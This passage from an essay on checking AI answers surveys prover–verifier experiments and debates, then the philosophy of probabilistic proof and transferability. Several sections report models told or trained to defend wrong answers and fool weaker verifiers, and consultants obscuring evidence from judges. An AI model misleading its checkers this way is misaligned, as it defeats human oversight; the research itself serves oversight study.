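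The second experiment is closer to real use. The researchers took Python problems from a standard collection, drew two solutions to each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o then acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a program met its description. After eight rounds of training, verifiers that questioned one or two provers were around 11 per cent more accurate than a verifier trained on its own.

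Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline. The solo verifier already accepted too few programs, and training only on exchanges that ended in a correct verdict made it accept even fewer. Replacing some of its verdicts with the true answers during training raised its accuracy sharply, but the effect on the interactive protocols was small and mixed.

Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases where the verifier's verdict was wrong every time. Most protocols did much better on this measure than the solo verifier, and the one with two cooperating provers did best. This count is closer to an error bound than average accuracy is, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers the researchers trained. A different prover might be able to hide bugs that these could not. The researchers warn that their methods do not guarantee safety, and that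 such training partly rewards a powerful model for misleading a weaker one, a skill it might also use on people.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained language models in a similar game, mainly to make solutions easier for people to read. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool during training. Zhang and colleagues add that people with limited time found the resulting solutions easier to check. However, there is still no known limit on how often a new prover could fool the trained verifier.

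### Deliberation between two language models

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes *Prover–Verifier Deliberation*, a method that requires no training. One language model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. A second model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim it finds weakest. The prover can reply with more support or change its answer. If the verifier has not accepted by its twelfth turn, the exchange ends in rejection. An answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

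The method is structured like an interactive proof but, as its designers state, has no error bound. The second model's challenges are more like Brooks's questions to ChatGPT than like random vectors, except that they come from a different model.

The experiments used two sets of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard for non-experts even with web access. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a broader and harder test of expert knowledge, and the experiments used 513 multiple-choice questions from it. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the runs. The last two columns show how many of the prover's wrong and right *first* answers the verifier accepted without a change.

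| Test | Prover and verifier | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
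| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

Sedoc and colleagues themselves report a smaller gap for the first pair on GPQA, with 84.2 per cent accuracy for accepted answers and 52.2 per cent for the rest. The exact gap is uncertain, but it is above 30 percentage points in both papers. Sedoc and colleagues also report a gap of 4.3 points on HLE for a third pair, Claude Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues exclude this pair because the records do not show whether the prover changed its answers.

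The last two columns show how strongly a verifier's acceptance counts as evidence that an answer is right. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. On GPQA, that factor is about 12 for the GPT-5.4 pair, less than the 16 that four of Freivalds' random vectors guarantee, and about 4.5 for Sonnet and Haiku. On HLE, it falls to 2 for the strongest pair and to 0.8 for Sonnet and Haiku, so Haiku's acceptance slightly lowered the odds that an answer was right. That drop could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the gap in accuracy runs from −13.9 to +0.1 points, but there is no sign that Haiku's acceptance helped.

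High accuracy among accepted answers can also be misleading. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover, 97.3 per cent of the accepted answers were right, but so were 90.7 per cent of those not accepted. The prover was so good at these questions that the verifier could add little. The prover gave only eight wrong first answers, too few to tell much about how well the verifier catches errors.

In a test by Sedoc and colleagues, agreement between repeated answers from Sonnet was at least as good a guide to correctness as deliberation with Haiku. They sampled eight answers from Sonnet for each GPQA question. All eight agreed on 72 per cent of the questions, and 91.5 per cent of those answers were right. Deliberation did worse even when Haiku had to issue at least one challenge before accepting an answer. Under that stricter rule, Haiku accepted 65 per cent of the answers, and 89.9 per cent of those were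 right.

However, the two methods caught different mistakes. All eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and deliberation rejected 8 of those answers. When both methods indicated high confidence, 96.3 per cent of the answers were right.

Separating the prover and verifier roles also helped. When Sonnet played both in a single response, it accepted every answer unless the instructions required at least one challenge. With that requirement, the gap between accepted and other answers was 13.6 points, compared with 32 points when Haiku was the verifier.

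These runs assume that the prover defends the answer it favours. To test what happens otherwise, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which was not told about the deception, accepted 12 of the 198 false defences, or 6.1 per cent. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

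Haiku did worse against Sonnet's honest mistakes, accepting 7 of 47, or 15 per cent. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the honest mistakes come from questions Sonnet found hard, while the deliberate ones covered the whole test, including questions on which a false argument is probably easier to spot. The researchers did not repeat the stress test on HLE, where Haiku accepted about a third of the honest mistakes. They also point out that two deceptive strategies do not represent all possible ones, so the 9.1 per cent is not an error bound. A prover trained against Haiku for weeks might fool it much more often.

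No human took part in any of these runs, so they give no figure for a person's checking errors.

### People judging AI arguments

Most research with human judges has compared two arrangements. In *consultancy*, one AI model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions, much as a chatbot does with its user. *Debate* adds a second model that argues for the opposite answer. Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran the main early experiments, some with human judges and some with language models. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' study, human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

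Hammond and Adam-Day report that in Kenton and colleagues' study, which used language models as judges, debate beat consultancy but gave relatively little benefit over the judge working alone. This does not show that debate makes a weak judge reliable. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that training models to argue made judges more accurate in debates but not in consultancies, where the model has no opponent. Ordinary users are unlikely to get this benefit, because they usually have one chatbot and no opponent to set against it.

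Other early studies gave people help with checking, and the results depended on the kind of help. Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations from a language model made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept claims when the explanation was convincing and wrong. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. Both kinds of help are text from a model, but a critique directs the reader to a particular place where something may be wrong, while an explanation of a wrong answer gives her more reasons to believe it. The 2020 experiment with judges who each saw one step had already shown that splitting up the work does not automatically solve the problem.

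Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which people deliberated with a language model about graduate admissions. Zhang and colleagues report that the system improved both the decisions and people's sense of when to rely on the AI. But the study was exploratory, and admissions decisions are partly a matter of judgement, so its results have little bearing on how often people miss a definite error.

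None of these experiments gave people checks with a known error bound. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a study of how people carry out such checks, but had not yet run it. One group would review the whole claim at once, a second would make small checks against a fixed set of evidence, and a third would make the same small checks but request evidence from the model as they went. Comparing the first two groups would show whether smaller checks help, and comparing the last two would show whether the conversation adds anything. The researchers would also record which checks people made, to distinguish answers that had passed a test from those that had only been defended with plausible arguments.

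### Verifiers near the limit of their competence

A verifier must be able to carry out the check, even if it can't answer the question itself. The GCD verifier does a few pieces of arithmetic and would be just as reliable against a prover a million times more powerful. In the graph experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day varied the size of the verifier's network. The prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the task alone but had enough capacity to learn to query the prover. Smaller verifiers failed even with help.

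When checking means judging an argument, the two abilities are harder to separate. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a weak verifier can still catch errors of reasoning. In a chemistry derivation, it can check whether the second step follows from the first and detect a wrong sign without having the answer. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 16 per cent of GPT-5.4's chemistry answers on GPQA, and all of those were correct. But a verifier has no basis for challenging a false statement of fact if it lacks the relevant knowledge. On this account, Haiku challenges what it partly understands on HLE and, in the paper's words, "accepts what it cannot evaluate at all". Zhang and colleagues treat this as one possible explanation, because testing it would require a record of what the verifier checked.

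A stronger verifier seems to help, though the evidence is limited. When Sedoc and colleagues replaced Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average number of challenge rounds rose from 1.9 to 14.3. Accepted answers were no more accurate, but the stronger verifier separated them better from rejected answers, whose accuracy fell from 90.7 to 80.0 per cent. That run also allowed up to six attempts per question, which may account for part of the difference. Even the strongest pair on HLE was unreliable in some subjects. Only a third of the physics answers it accepted were right, compared with about three quarters in mathematics.

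The transcript may give the user no sign that a question is too hard for the verifier, because Haiku's acceptances have the same form on both tests. Sedoc and colleagues describe the collapse of the gap on HLE as a warning that requires no knowledge of the right answers. But calculating the gap requires correctness labels, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A user could first test the pair on similar questions with known answers, but the results might not hold for her own question.

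## Whether a tiny error probability can give knowledge

When a check has an error bound, the verifier can make the bound as small as she likes. With a hundred random bases, a composite number passes the Miller–Rabin test less than once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Mathematicians don't doubt that a number that passes is prime, yet most would deny that anyone *knows* it is. According to Fallis, a number gets onto the list of largest known primes only if someone has a *deductive proof*, an argument that guarantees its conclusion when every step is correct. If mathematicians are right, a person who accepts an AI system's answer after a randomized check doesn't know that the answer is right either, however small the bound.

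### Fallis's challenge

Since the 1990s, Fallis has asked whether mathematicians have an epistemic reason for this attitude, one that concerns finding truth and avoiding error. They may find proofs more beautiful or need them to get grants, but those reasons are not epistemic. He doubts that an epistemic reason exists, since mathematicians accept very long proofs, proofs with gaps and some proofs that rely on computers, and the chance of error in these can be far higher than in a randomized test. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a mailing-list post, he is inclined to think that results confirmed by such tests belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

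Fallis's main example compares two ways of establishing that a number n is prime. Trial division, which divides n by every number up to its square root, counts as a proof, but the Miller–Rabin test does not. Fallis argues that a person is more likely to make a mistake in trial division, because it takes vastly more calculations when n is large. But if n is the product of two large primes, only one of the divisions can reveal this, and only a mistake in that one matters, so the number of calculations is not quite the right comparison. The test's real advantage is that one round can catch a composite number that another round missed. Suppose a person gets one division in a thousand wrong, and one in ten of the much longer calculations for a random base, and every mistake makes n look prime. The product of two large primes then passes trial division once in a thousand times, but passes the test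 with ten random bases at most about once in 76,000.

Easwaran reviews the most important reasons that Fallis considers and rejects, beginning with certainty. Journals sometimes have to withdraw seriously flawed papers, and Alfred Kempe's "proof" that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the mistake. Fallis also describes two groups of topologists who claimed contradictory results, where mathematicians checked both proofs and could not find the error in either. Asking only for a high degree of certainty doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to admit the longest accepted proofs also admits a test with enough random bases.

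A proof may give *conditional certainty*, meaning that its conclusion must be true if nobody has made a mistake, whereas a randomized test can go wrong even when the verifier does everything right. But published proofs routinely leave out steps. Kurt Gödel's published argument for his second incompleteness theorem relied on the claim that a formal system could reproduce an earlier proof of his, which he had given only informally, and a full proof did not appear for decades. If a gap is not a mistake as long as the conclusion follows, then, as Easwaran points out, a "proof" that jumps straight from the axioms to a true theorem contains no mistakes either.

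The remaining candidate is *a priori warrant*, a justification that does not depend on experience. Mathematicians who work through a long calculation rely on paper, blackboards and computers to preserve what they have written. If their warrant is still a priori, Fallis sees no reason to say otherwise about a Miller–Rabin test. The comparison is imperfect because paper only has to preserve the steps of an argument, while a test also depends on the claim that a physical process produced random numbers, which no one can verify by reading.

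In *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, Hamami accepts Fallis's point about error rates, which philosophers call the reliability argument. People can make proof checking as reliable as they like by adding referees, and a randomized test by adding random bases, so comparing the two makes sense only for a given amount of effort. He sees a difference over time, because mathematicians who keep checking a proof with repairable mistakes should eventually arrive at a correct one, which guarantees the conclusion, whereas a randomized test never gets beyond high probability.

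Fallis has a partial answer, since anyone who doubts a result can draw more bases and, if the number is composite, will very probably find out soon. With enough *different* bases, the test becomes a proof. A composite number passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases, so if 29 passes with eight different bases out of 28, it must be prime. For a 300-digit number, this would take more than 10²⁹⁸ bases, so in practice Hamami's difference remains. But that difference concerns what mathematicians can eventually achieve, and does not show that a person whose number has just passed lacks knowledge.

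### Lottery propositions

Suppose someone buys one of the 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a single winner, and her ticket will in fact lose. Its chance of losing is 99.99 per cent. Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, reports a wide consensus among epistemologists that before the draw she does not know her ticket will lose. "My ticket will lose" is a *lottery proposition*, a claim that is very probable on statistical grounds alone.

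If she knew her ticket would lose, she could flatly tell a friend, "This ticket is a loser," and that seems wrong before the draw. It would also be odd for her to keep the ticket. The second point is weaker, because a small chance of a large prize is reason enough to keep it.

The consensus is puzzling because people claim to know many things that are less probable. Ochoa Echeverria gives the examples of knowing that a shop is open because a neighbour said so, or that a colleague is called Peter because one remembers the introduction. Neighbours and memories may well be wrong more often than once in 10,000. The ticket holder can even know she has lost from hearing the result on the radio, although announcers sometimes misread numbers. The size of the chance of error therefore can't be what prevents her from knowing before the draw, and epistemologists have not agreed on what does.

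The certainty that some ticket will win can't explain why ticket holders seem not to know that they have lost, either. In an example by the philosopher Keith DeRose, a billionaire gives out a million numbered tickets and draws one number from 100 million, so there is only a 1 per cent chance that anyone has won. Each holder still seems not to know that she has lost, even though she has good reason to think that nobody won.

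### Hamami's argument

Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, uses this consensus to answer Fallis. Suppose that n has passed the Miller–Rabin test, and recall that a *witness* is a base that exposes n as composite. The argument runs as follows:

1. The verifier knows, from the test alone, that n is prime. (Hamami assumes this in order to refute it.)
2. She also knows that a prime has no witnesses, since she can read this in Miller's or Rabin's paper.
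3. A person who competently deduces something from what she knows comes to know that too. This principle is called *closure*.
4. So she can know, of every number b below n that she never tried, that b is not a witness.
5. But "b is not a witness" is a lottery proposition. The lottery consists of drawing a number below n, and the witnesses are the winning tickets.
6. Nobody can know a lottery proposition on probabilistic evidence alone.

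Hamami concludes that the verifier does not know that n is prime. She knows only that it is very probably prime.

Hamami gives a parallel case with an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, say ten times, and gets a white ball each time. If she knows that every ball in the urn is white, she can deduce that the next one will not be black. He expects most people to deny that she knows this before drawing the next ball.

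The argument applies to other randomized checks. If a verifier knows from testing twenty random vectors that a matrix product is correct, she can deduce that any vector she draws next will pass.

Hamami puts the probability that all the balls are white at more than 1 − 1/4¹⁰, which treats the error bound as if it were a posterior probability. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because it would apply to any high probability below 1.

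The balls in the urn stand or fall together, while the tickets in an ordinary lottery compete, but this difference also doesn't seem to explain why a ticket holder doesn't know that she has lost. Suppose DeRose's billionaire tosses a coin twenty times in private, and pays every ticket holder if it lands heads each time and nobody otherwise. These tickets stand or fall together, yet a holder who has heard only the rules still doesn't seem to know that she has lost.

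### Giving up closure

Some philosophers reject closure. In Fred Dretske's well-known example, a visitor to a zoo knows that the animal in front of her is a zebra but does not know that it isn't a mule painted to look like one. A verifier could similarly know that n is prime without knowing that 2 is not a witness.

This is hard to accept in mathematics, where people extend their knowledge mainly by deduction. She would have to say, "I know that n is prime and that primes have no witnesses, but I don't know whether 2 is a witness." Her deduction adds no risk, because given the theorem that primes have no witnesses, "2 is not a witness" is at least as probable as "n is prime". This case therefore differs from those that commonly lead people to doubt closure, where risks add up and, as Fallis notes, several highly probable results can together imply something that is not highly probable.

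### Evidence that depends on the truth

The comparison with a lottery is easier to challenge. A ticket holder would have the same evidence if her ticket were the winner. Easwaran points out that in a randomized test, a prime always passes and a composite number very rarely does, so the verifier's belief depends on whether the number is prime. He doesn't say whether this is enough for knowledge, only that it puts the verifier in a better position than the ticket holder. Paseau (2023) draws the same contrast in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, and also holds that the best evidence short of proof can give mathematical knowledge, a view he says very few people share.

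Hamami agrees that the test *tracks* whether n is prime in this sense. But he denies that the verifier tracks his lottery propositions, which are about the untried numbers. If b were a witness, she would still believe, before trying it, that it was not.

This reply assumes that n has already passed. On that assumption, she doesn't track whether n is prime either, since she would believe it was prime even if it were composite. Without the assumption, she tracks both whether n is prime and whether b is a witness. If b is a witness, then n is composite, and ten random bases would have exposed it in all but about one case in a million. Similarly, if the next ball were black, more than three quarters of the balls in the urn would be black, and the first ten draws would almost certainly have included one. The ticket holder has seen nothing that bears on her ticket in this way.

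The verifier does fail to track one claim: that her own run was not one of the rare runs in which a composite number passes. If it had been, she would still have believed that it wasn't. Hamami thinks it absurd that she could come to know this claim by deducing it from the test result. But eyesight raises the same problem. Someone who sees that a wall is white can deduce that it is not a yellow wall that merely looks white to her, yet if it were, she would still think it was white. If this objection ruled out knowledge from a test, it would also threaten most of what people know by looking.

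The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush defines knowledge partly in terms of tracking. Roughly, a person knows a claim if they would very probably believe it given that it is true and very probably not believe it given that it is false. They also know what they deduce from such claims. Suppose someone left ice cubes outside on a very hot day and hasn't gone to look. Roush denies that this person knows the ice cubes have melted, because they would believe it even in the unlikely case that the ice cubes had not melted. The person knows only that the ice cubes have *very probably* melted.

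Hamami wants to say that the verifier likewise does not know that n is prime. But he acknowledges that, on Roush's definition, she does know this, and by deduction she also knows that the untried numbers are not witnesses. He concludes that the definition gives the wrong result here. Someone who finds the definition plausible could equally conclude that the verifier knows more than Hamami allows.

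Definitions of this kind are hard to apply to mathematics, because a mathematical truth could not have been false. Robert Nozick's original version depends on what the person would believe if the claim were false. Paseau notes that on the standard treatment, every statement about what would happen if something impossible were the case counts as true. A lucky guess that a number is prime would then meet Nozick's condition, just as a proof would. Roush avoids this problem by using conditional probabilities, which works as long as the verifier can be unsure of a mathematical truth.

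Another popular condition for knowledge is *safety*, which requires that the person could not easily have been wrong. In mathematics, this condition has to cover similar beliefs that the same method would produce. Paseau describes someone who believes that 1³ + 5³ + 3³ = 153 because he thinks the cubes of any three-digit number's digits add up to that number. He is right about 153, but his method would have failed for almost any other number. The Miller–Rabin test, by contrast, is almost always right.

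Safety may not explain why the ticket holder lacks knowledge, though. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that supporters of safety struggle to exclude beliefs about lottery tickets without also excluding obvious cases of knowledge from experience. Ochoa Echeverria imagines a lottery in which the selection process could not easily have produced a different winner. If a ticket holder knows only the odds, her belief that she will lose is then safe, but it still isn't knowledge.

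Paseau's main argument is that none of the leading definitions of knowledge favours proof over other evidence. Each one either allows knowledge without proof or, like the theory that the known fact must cause the belief, doesn't apply to mathematics. This support is weaker than it may seem, because no definition has won general acceptance. Under the oldest one, justified true belief, the ticket holder's belief is also knowledge if a 99.99 per cent chance is enough to justify it. Paseau acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive and that very strong evidence for a true belief is not always enough for knowledge.

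### Fallible tests and fallible people

One can also accept that the ticket holder knows she will lose. Hamami is aware of only two epistemologists who do, Carolyn Morillo and Baron Reed. Someone who agrees with them can accept that the verifier knows both that n is prime and that no untried number is a witness, but then has to explain why it sounds wrong to announce before a draw that a ticket has lost.

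Most defenders of the test would rather compare it to eyesight, testimony and the checking of proofs, which are fallible but still give knowledge. Hamami replies that the verifier has evidence against her conclusion as well as for it. He takes this idea from Sharon Ryan, who says that a lottery ticket holder has strong evidence that her ticket will lose but also knows that some ticket will win. Someone who has seen only black ravens has no such evidence against the claim that all ravens are black. According to Hamami, the verifier knows before she starts that the test will sometimes pass a composite number.

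"Will" is too strong. If a computer had tested a trillion composite numbers every second since the Big Bang, with a hundred random bases each, it would almost certainly never have mistaken one for a prime. The verifier knows only that such an error *may* happen. Hamami thinks this is enough, because DeRose's lottery may not have a winner either. But mathematicians know just as well that a careful reader may miss a mistake in a proof, since this has happened many times. If knowing that a method can fail counts as evidence against each of its results, it also counts against checked proofs.

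Hamami denies that his argument leads to scepticism, because most epistemologists hold that people cannot know a lottery ticket will lose, yet accept the rest of what people ordinarily know. But that position requires some difference between lottery tickets and ordinary evidence, and Hamami needs one that groups the randomized test with the tickets. Tracking groups the test with ordinary evidence, while knowing that errors are possible groups even proof-checking with the tickets.

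### Errors that are merely bad luck

The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed a difference that separates the test from a proof. He says that evidence gives a claim *normic support* if it would be abnormal, and so need explaining, for the claim to be false given that evidence. If a neighbour says that the shop is open and it turns out to be shut, there must be some explanation, such as that she misremembered the hours or the owner fell ill. But if a lottery ticket wins against odds of 10,000 to 1, nothing needs explaining. Smith holds that a belief without normic support is not justified, however probable it is, and so cannot be knowledge.

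Hamami observes that this applies to the Miller–Rabin test. If n passes the test but turns out to be composite, nobody has necessarily made a mistake, because the random draws may have missed the witnesses. By contrast, when someone accepts a bad proof, the proof contains a wrong step, and there is some reason the reader overlooked it.

Fallis had considered a similar explanation in 2002, that mathematicians do not want to be wrong merely through bad luck. He agreed that this would account for their practice, but he couldn't see why they should care so much about avoiding this kind of error when the test can make errors less frequent overall. Smith can answer that normic support is part of what it means for a belief to be justified, but that gives a person who wants to avoid false beliefs no reason to prefer normic support to a lower error rate.

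Moreover, a real error after a long run would probably call for an explanation. If a number passed the test for a hundred random bases and then turned out to be composite, a sensible verifier would suspect the program or the random number generator, where nearly all the remaining risk lies, rather than bad luck. A defender of Smith could reply that knowledge depends on whether the error *could* have happened without anything abnormal, and that each of a hundred unlucky draws is normal. But by that standard, the verifier would lack knowledge because of something that will almost certainly never happen, while a reader of proofs could have knowledge despite errors of a kind that do happen. The case for denying her knowledge depends largely on whether that standard is reasonable.

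### Bare statistics in court

Fallis compares mathematicians to medieval courts. A court could use circumstantial evidence, such as blood on a person's clothes, to decide whom to suspect, but it needed a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a capital crime. Mathematicians likewise use randomized tests to find numbers that are probably prime, and then look for a proof.

Modern courts still treat some statistics differently from other evidence. Ochoa Echeverria compares two cases. In one, a base rate makes a claim 90 per cent likely. In the other, the same claim is supported by an eyewitness who is about 70 per cent reliable. Courts would normally hold someone liable on the eyewitness's word but not on the base rate alone. Philosophers call this the *proof paradox* because courts reject the evidence that makes the claim more probable.

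In 1986, Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a case of this kind, in which a cab causes an accident and one company owns most of the cabs in town. She argued that a court needs *individualized* evidence, which has a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. A witness may report seeing one of the company's cabs because one was there, but the company's share of the town's cabs would be the same whichever cab caused the accident. This requirement is hard to apply to a randomized test, because a number's being prime does not cause anything.

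David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that the important difference is *sensitivity*. If the defendant had been innocent, the witness would probably not have identified him, but the statistics would have been the same. By this standard, a randomized test is sensitive like the witness, while an AI system's track record, like the company's share of the cabs, is not.

The three authors doubted that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake, and argued from incentives instead. If courts convicted people on statistics about a group, a member of the group would have less reason to obey the law, because the evidence against him would be much the same whether or not he obeyed it. The argument also applies to AI systems that are rewarded in training for getting answers accepted. If users accept answers based only on the system's record, a wrong answer is as likely to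 be accepted as a right one, while a randomized check makes acceptance depend on the answer itself.

DNA evidence is a closer parallel to a randomized test. A laboratory reports a match and estimates the probability that an unrelated person would match by chance, which may be less than one in a billion. Courts rely on such matches, usually along with other evidence, even though a coincidental match would just be bad luck. If courts required normic support, a match alone could never be enough, however rare the profile.

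### Belief and acceptance without knowledge

Hamami limits his argument to knowledge and allows that a person may still justifiably believe or rationally accept a claim because of a randomized test. In his paper on reliable processes, he writes that someone who has run the Miller–Rabin test would be justified in believing that the number is prime, although mathematicians would not accept this justification in their own work. This view is incompatible with Smith's account, under which a belief without normic support is not justified at all. Anyone who says that the verifier has a justified belief but not knowledge therefore needs another explanation of what she lacks.

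Allowing probability to justify belief also creates a problem, which Henry Kyburg pointed out in 1961. Suppose the odds justify a person in believing of any given ticket in a lottery that it will lose. If she may always combine her justified beliefs, she is also justified in believing that every ticket will lose, even though she knows that one will win. Ochoa Echeverria argues that justified beliefs cannot always be combined. A verifier who accepts many answers has good reason to agree, because the chance that at least one of them is wrong grows with their number. She can justifiably believe each answer without believing that all of them are correct.

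*Rational acceptance* means using a claim as a basis for action, and it depends on how probable the claim is and how serious an error would be. Fallis (2002), in *Response to “What is the Goal of Proof?”*, gives the example of a scientist who needs primes for an encryption scheme. Running the test seems easier and more reliable than proving the numbers prime, and Fallis doubts that the scientist would prefer a proof.

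Whether the verifier also has knowledge affects what she may tell other people. An engineer whose matrix product has passed checks with forty random vectors can use it. But when a colleague asks whether the product is correct, she should say "almost certainly" if Hamami is right, whereas she may be entitled to say "yes" if Paseau is right.

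## What one person's check shows to others

When the engineer tells her colleague that the matrix product passed forty random checks, he has only her word that she ran them. If she had given him a proof, he could have checked it himself without trusting her.

In December 2005 Michael Rabin, who proved the error bound of the Miller–Rabin test, suggested at a meeting of logicians that randomized arguments are "non-transferable", but he did not clearly explain the term. Easwaran defines an argument as *transferable* if a reader with the right expertise can become convinced of its conclusion from its steps alone, without knowing anything about how the author produced them. Fallis could find no epistemic reason for mathematicians' refusal to accept randomized tests as proofs, and Easwaran offers their non-transferability as that reason.

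### A list of passed tests

Suppose a paper claims that 3,215,031,751 is prime and lists 100 bases for which it passes the Miller–Rabin test. The claim is false, since the number is 151 × 751 × 28,351, but a reader who repeats all 100 calculations will find no mistake, and the evidence will look overwhelming. The number passes the test for just under a quarter of the smaller numbers (797,343,750 of them), so an author can get 100 such bases by trying about 400 at random and leaving out the ones that show the number is composite.

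An honest author knows that she drew the bases without regard to the number being tested, but the reader has to take her word for it. The reader can't confirm it from the list, because a fair draw is equally likely to produce any list of 100 bases, including a hand-picked one.

A reader can check an ordinary proof without trusting its author. In 2011 Edward Nelson announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. The blog post *Deductive proofs* recounts how other mathematicians immediately started looking for a mistake, Terence Tao found one, and Nelson withdrew the claim. Tao didn't need to know how Nelson had worked, because everything the argument relied on was on the page. The post compares the reader of a proof to an opponent in a debate who tries to block every step. Such an opponent wouldn't take the author's word that she hadn't picked her numbers by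 hand.

Easwaran grants that mathematicians learn a great deal from each other's say-so, but holds that no accepted result should *depend* on it. If every published argument is transferable, later mathematicians can go back over old work when standards of rigour rise, and find mistakes that the first readers missed. They could not do that with a result that depended on the random numbers somebody's computer once drew. This benefit goes to the community, so a mathematician working alone would lose nothing by relying on random tests.

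### Fixed lists and computer proofs

If everyone had to use the same list of bases, authors could not pick their own. Easwaran considers taking the bases from the digits of π or, in case the number being tested is connected with π, from a published table of distances between stars. But an author may still be able to choose the number. For example, the composite number 3,215,031,751 passes the test with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, so anyone using those four as the standard list would accept it as prime. An author whose theorem needs just one prime from some large set could search the set for a composite number that passes with every base on the list. Easwaran allows that a long enough list might work when the problem leaves only one number to test.

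Computer proofs are a borderline case. A reader can inspect the program, run it and check any part of its reasoning, but will not check all of it. Easwaran takes this borderline status to support his account, because mathematicians in 2009 were also unsure whether to accept such proofs. The *Annals of Mathematics* had spent several years reviewing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and then accepted only the part that did not rely on a computer.

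### Jackson's reply

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objects that ordinary proofs would fail a strict version of this test too. A published proof might state that 3/10 is less than 4/13 without giving a reason. One reader will compare 0.3 with 0.307…, while another will cross-multiply and compare 39 with 40. They fill the gap with different arguments, but nobody thinks this makes the proof defective.

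He argues that randomized tests work the same way. Suppose an author writes that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, that readers can confirm this by running as many rounds of Miller–Rabin as they find convincing, and that she ran 100 rounds with certain bases. Jackson treats her report of the 100 rounds as history, like a remark that she first proved one of her lemmas in a different way. Readers can't verify that remark from the page either, and nobody expects them to. The mathematical content is the claim and a method for checking it, and both pass from author to reader. A reader who is more doubtful than the author can run more rounds. Jackson says that insisting readers use only deduction would assume from the start that deduction is superior.

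Easwaran anticipated part of this. A reader who runs her own test draws different bases, so she does not end up with the author's argument. That answer is weak by itself, since the readers who filled the gap about 3/10 also ended up with different arguments. More importantly, the readers differ in what they can pass on. The one who cross-multiplied can write down "39 < 40", and the next reader needs nothing else. The one who ran Miller–Rabin is in the same position as the original author, convinced by a draw that nobody else can inspect. Until the next reader runs the test herself, being told to run it gives her no reason to believe the claim, because anyone could attach the same instruction to a composite number.

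D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, makes the distinction clearer by pointing out that mathematicians often accept proofs with real mistakes, provided experts could repair them with existing methods. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements that others later fixed, and he still gets the credit for the proof. Referees often do not check every line. So an accepted proof need not contain everything an expert needs to become convinced. But it must be *evaluable*, meaning that a competent reader could in principle check each step independently. A list of supposedly random bases fails this weaker requirement, because no reader, however competent, can check from the list that they were random.

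Even so, transferability may not justify mathematicians' refusal to accept randomized tests. Fallis (2013), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, agrees that the community's goals matter and that he had earlier considered only individuals' goals. But he denies that the goals served by transferability explain why mathematicians reject these tests *completely*. A community that valued transferable arguments would have reason to replace a test with a proof whenever it could, but not obviously to treat a claim as unestablished when a test is all it has. Physicists can't transfer their experiments in this sense either, but they publish them in enough detail for others to repeat. Easwaran himself doesn't settle whether mathematicians should do the same and accept a somewhat less open body of knowledge in exchange for a much larger one.

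### A proof that convinces one person

Jackson's reply works for primes because anyone who has the number can run the test. Checking an interactive proof also requires the prover to answer questions. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the idea and defined it so that the recipient of the proof must actively ask those questions. Someone who only reads the answers afterwards may learn nothing from them.

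The standard example is a proof that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. It comes from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. The textbook *Cryptography* illustrates it with two small graphs:

| Graph | Links between points |
|---|---|
| First | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–1 |
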